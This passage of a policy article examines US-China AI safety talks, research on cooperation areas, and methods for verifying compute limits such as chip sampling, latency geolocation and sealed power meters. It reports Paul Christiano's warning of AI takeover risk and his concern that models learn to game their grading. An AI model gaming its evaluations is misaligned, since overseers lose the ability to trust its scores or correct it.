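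Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about shared infrastructure and evaluations. Computers that two countries buy for safety research could also train a dangerous model. A test of whether an AI system can help build a biological weapon may reveal what a government knows about such weapons. They did not rule out cooperation in these areas and thought some basic software for running tests would be safe enough to share.

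Even the safer areas carry risks. A country that helps to design a verification device might hide a flaw in it that lets the country cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Countries also tend to use standards to favour their own companies. The study did not measure these risks or compare them with the benefits.

For the other study, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included government policies, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages, marked 430 passages and sorted the passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two researchers then separately rated the overlap between the two countries' views on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

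| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Unreliable systems, and too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, and systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations and adversarial testing |
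| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability and pilot projects |

Agreement was strongest on fairly uncontroversial subjects. The weak overlap on disclosure and risk assessment is a bad sign for the incident channel, which depends on both. Agreement on a broad heading can hide differences. Both countries worried about AI and chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was whether a model made such weapons easier to build than without AI. Officials from the two countries could run tests with similar names and learn different things from them.

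Some of these results are probably out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since cancelled. Siddiqui and colleagues found that loss of control received much more attention in American documents than in Chinese ones, but Xi now speaks about it at summits. The researchers also sorted the passages using their own judgement and did not formally measure how consistently different people would sort them.

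Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS scientists' dialogues, was a lead researcher on both studies, so they are not independent. Their findings are still useful together. Model evaluations are a natural subject for talks because both countries already want them, but sharing methods is much safer than sharing the results of the most sensitive tests. Research on verification can begin long before countries would use it to check compliance with a limit.

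### What could inspectors verify?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from discovering something new. An inspector might confirm that a company used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Finding out everything the model can do is much harder.

Chips are the easiest place to start because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Governments could require manufacturers to register each chip and let inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are there is about 5% (0.99^300). They would therefore have about a 95% chance of discovering the deception by checking 0.3% of the chips.

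Inspectors might be able to learn roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip with a secure identity answers a signal within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

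These checks would work only for registered chips. They would miss smuggled chips, older chips and any that a government secretly made in its own factories. The owner might also tamper with a chip's identity. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how computing hardware is used are still at an early stage. They suggest spot checks on shipments as a backup to the technical methods.

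Inspectors could count the chips inside a large data centre and install sealed meters to record how much power the chips use. But they might also learn about the centre's security systems or weaknesses in its hardware. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by permitting only approved sensors that recorded limited detail. A sealed device in a data centre could likewise report only the figures that the two governments had agreed to share.

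Inspectors would also have to tell training runs from ordinary use, which is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat short parts of the training and check the results against the fingerprints. The method would have to protect the company's data and work on chips that remain under their owner's control, and nobody has used it to enforce an agreement between rival countries.

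Such checks could still be useful even if they missed some chips, because inspectors would only have to find hidden groups large enough to exceed the limit in a practical amount of time. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while a government with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years.

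That advantage shrinks as engineers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years the 1,000 hidden chips could produce the same ability in about one year. The parties would have to lower the agreement's limit regularly, and might have to negotiate each change.

Some things would remain almost impossible to verify. Inspectors could not prove that nobody had copied a model's weights, or that a laboratory had not discovered a more efficient training method. They could confirm how a company had trained a declared model, but not that it had no undeclared models. They also could not reliably show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because testers may fail to bring it out. Mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended are not yet adequate for language models, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

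Several of the red lines that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing prohibit certain abilities, but inspectors can check chips and computing power more easily than abilities. A verified agreement would probably have to limit computing power as a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. It could then restrict some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need little computing power.

### Is there time for gradual steps?

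MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and limits on releasing models should come only after a gradual process has restored some trust. For now, they do not want the official talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They treat the mismatched delegations in Geneva as a warning that officials who cannot yet hold a productive meeting about testing are unlikely to agree on what their companies may build.

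Xiao also thinks official progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence, and recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The United States introduced new chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders still met, but it is hard to tell whether the controls harmed the AI dialogue.

The most serious objection to this approach is that AI is advancing too fast. Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks in November 2023, and almost three years passed before their governments agreed on an incident line. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they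 are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's warning is one expert's judgement, and such a forecast is difficult to test before it is too late. But if there were even a one-in-ten chance that it was right, it would be reckless for a government to plan on reaching binding limits in the 2040s. In their London statement, the IDAIS scientists warned of cyberattacks on an even shorter timescale.

Multilateral diplomacy is no faster. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding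 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, drafting rules for one military use of AI will have taken two of Christiano's three years.

Gradualists can reply that urgency does not make an agreement easier to check. A government that signed a limit it could not verify might feel safer than it was, or secretly break the limit because it expected its rival to do the same. Failed negotiations could also leave the two sides more suspicious of each other. These are good reasons not to rush into a broad treaty, but they do not show that the two governments must trust each other before agreeing to any limit.

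Some former officials and analysts would start with more ambitious goals. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, wants to use the talks to seek agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire also supports tight export controls, so his proposal does not depend on friendly relations. But China may object that it would bear most of the burden, much as Soviet officials did when Baruch asked them to reveal their uranium first. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that a crisis mechanism could define red lines on cyber operations, biological security and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next round of talks.

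A narrow agreement could start with verification. Each government might declare its data centres above a certain size and let the other install sealed power meters at a few of them. This would not restrict AI development, so a country that complied would lose little except some secrecy if the other cheated. If the meters worked, the governments could use them to enforce a temporary cap on the largest training runs. The cap could expire after six months unless both governments renewed it, which would reduce the harm if its terms proved bad.

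Agreements that are easy to verify may cover the least important dangers. A cap on large training runs, for example, would do nothing about a dangerous model that criminals had already downloaded. Such agreements would also need political support that was missing in November 2026. At the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent had sounded more flexible nine days earlier, predicting that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

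The two approaches conflict less over first steps. Gradualists want experts to compare testing methods, and people who want early limits need reliable meters and secure chips, which will take years to develop. Both kinds of work can start while the governments still distrust each other. If the governments postpone verification research until they are ready to negotiate limits, they will have to choose between a long delay and an agreement that nobody can check.
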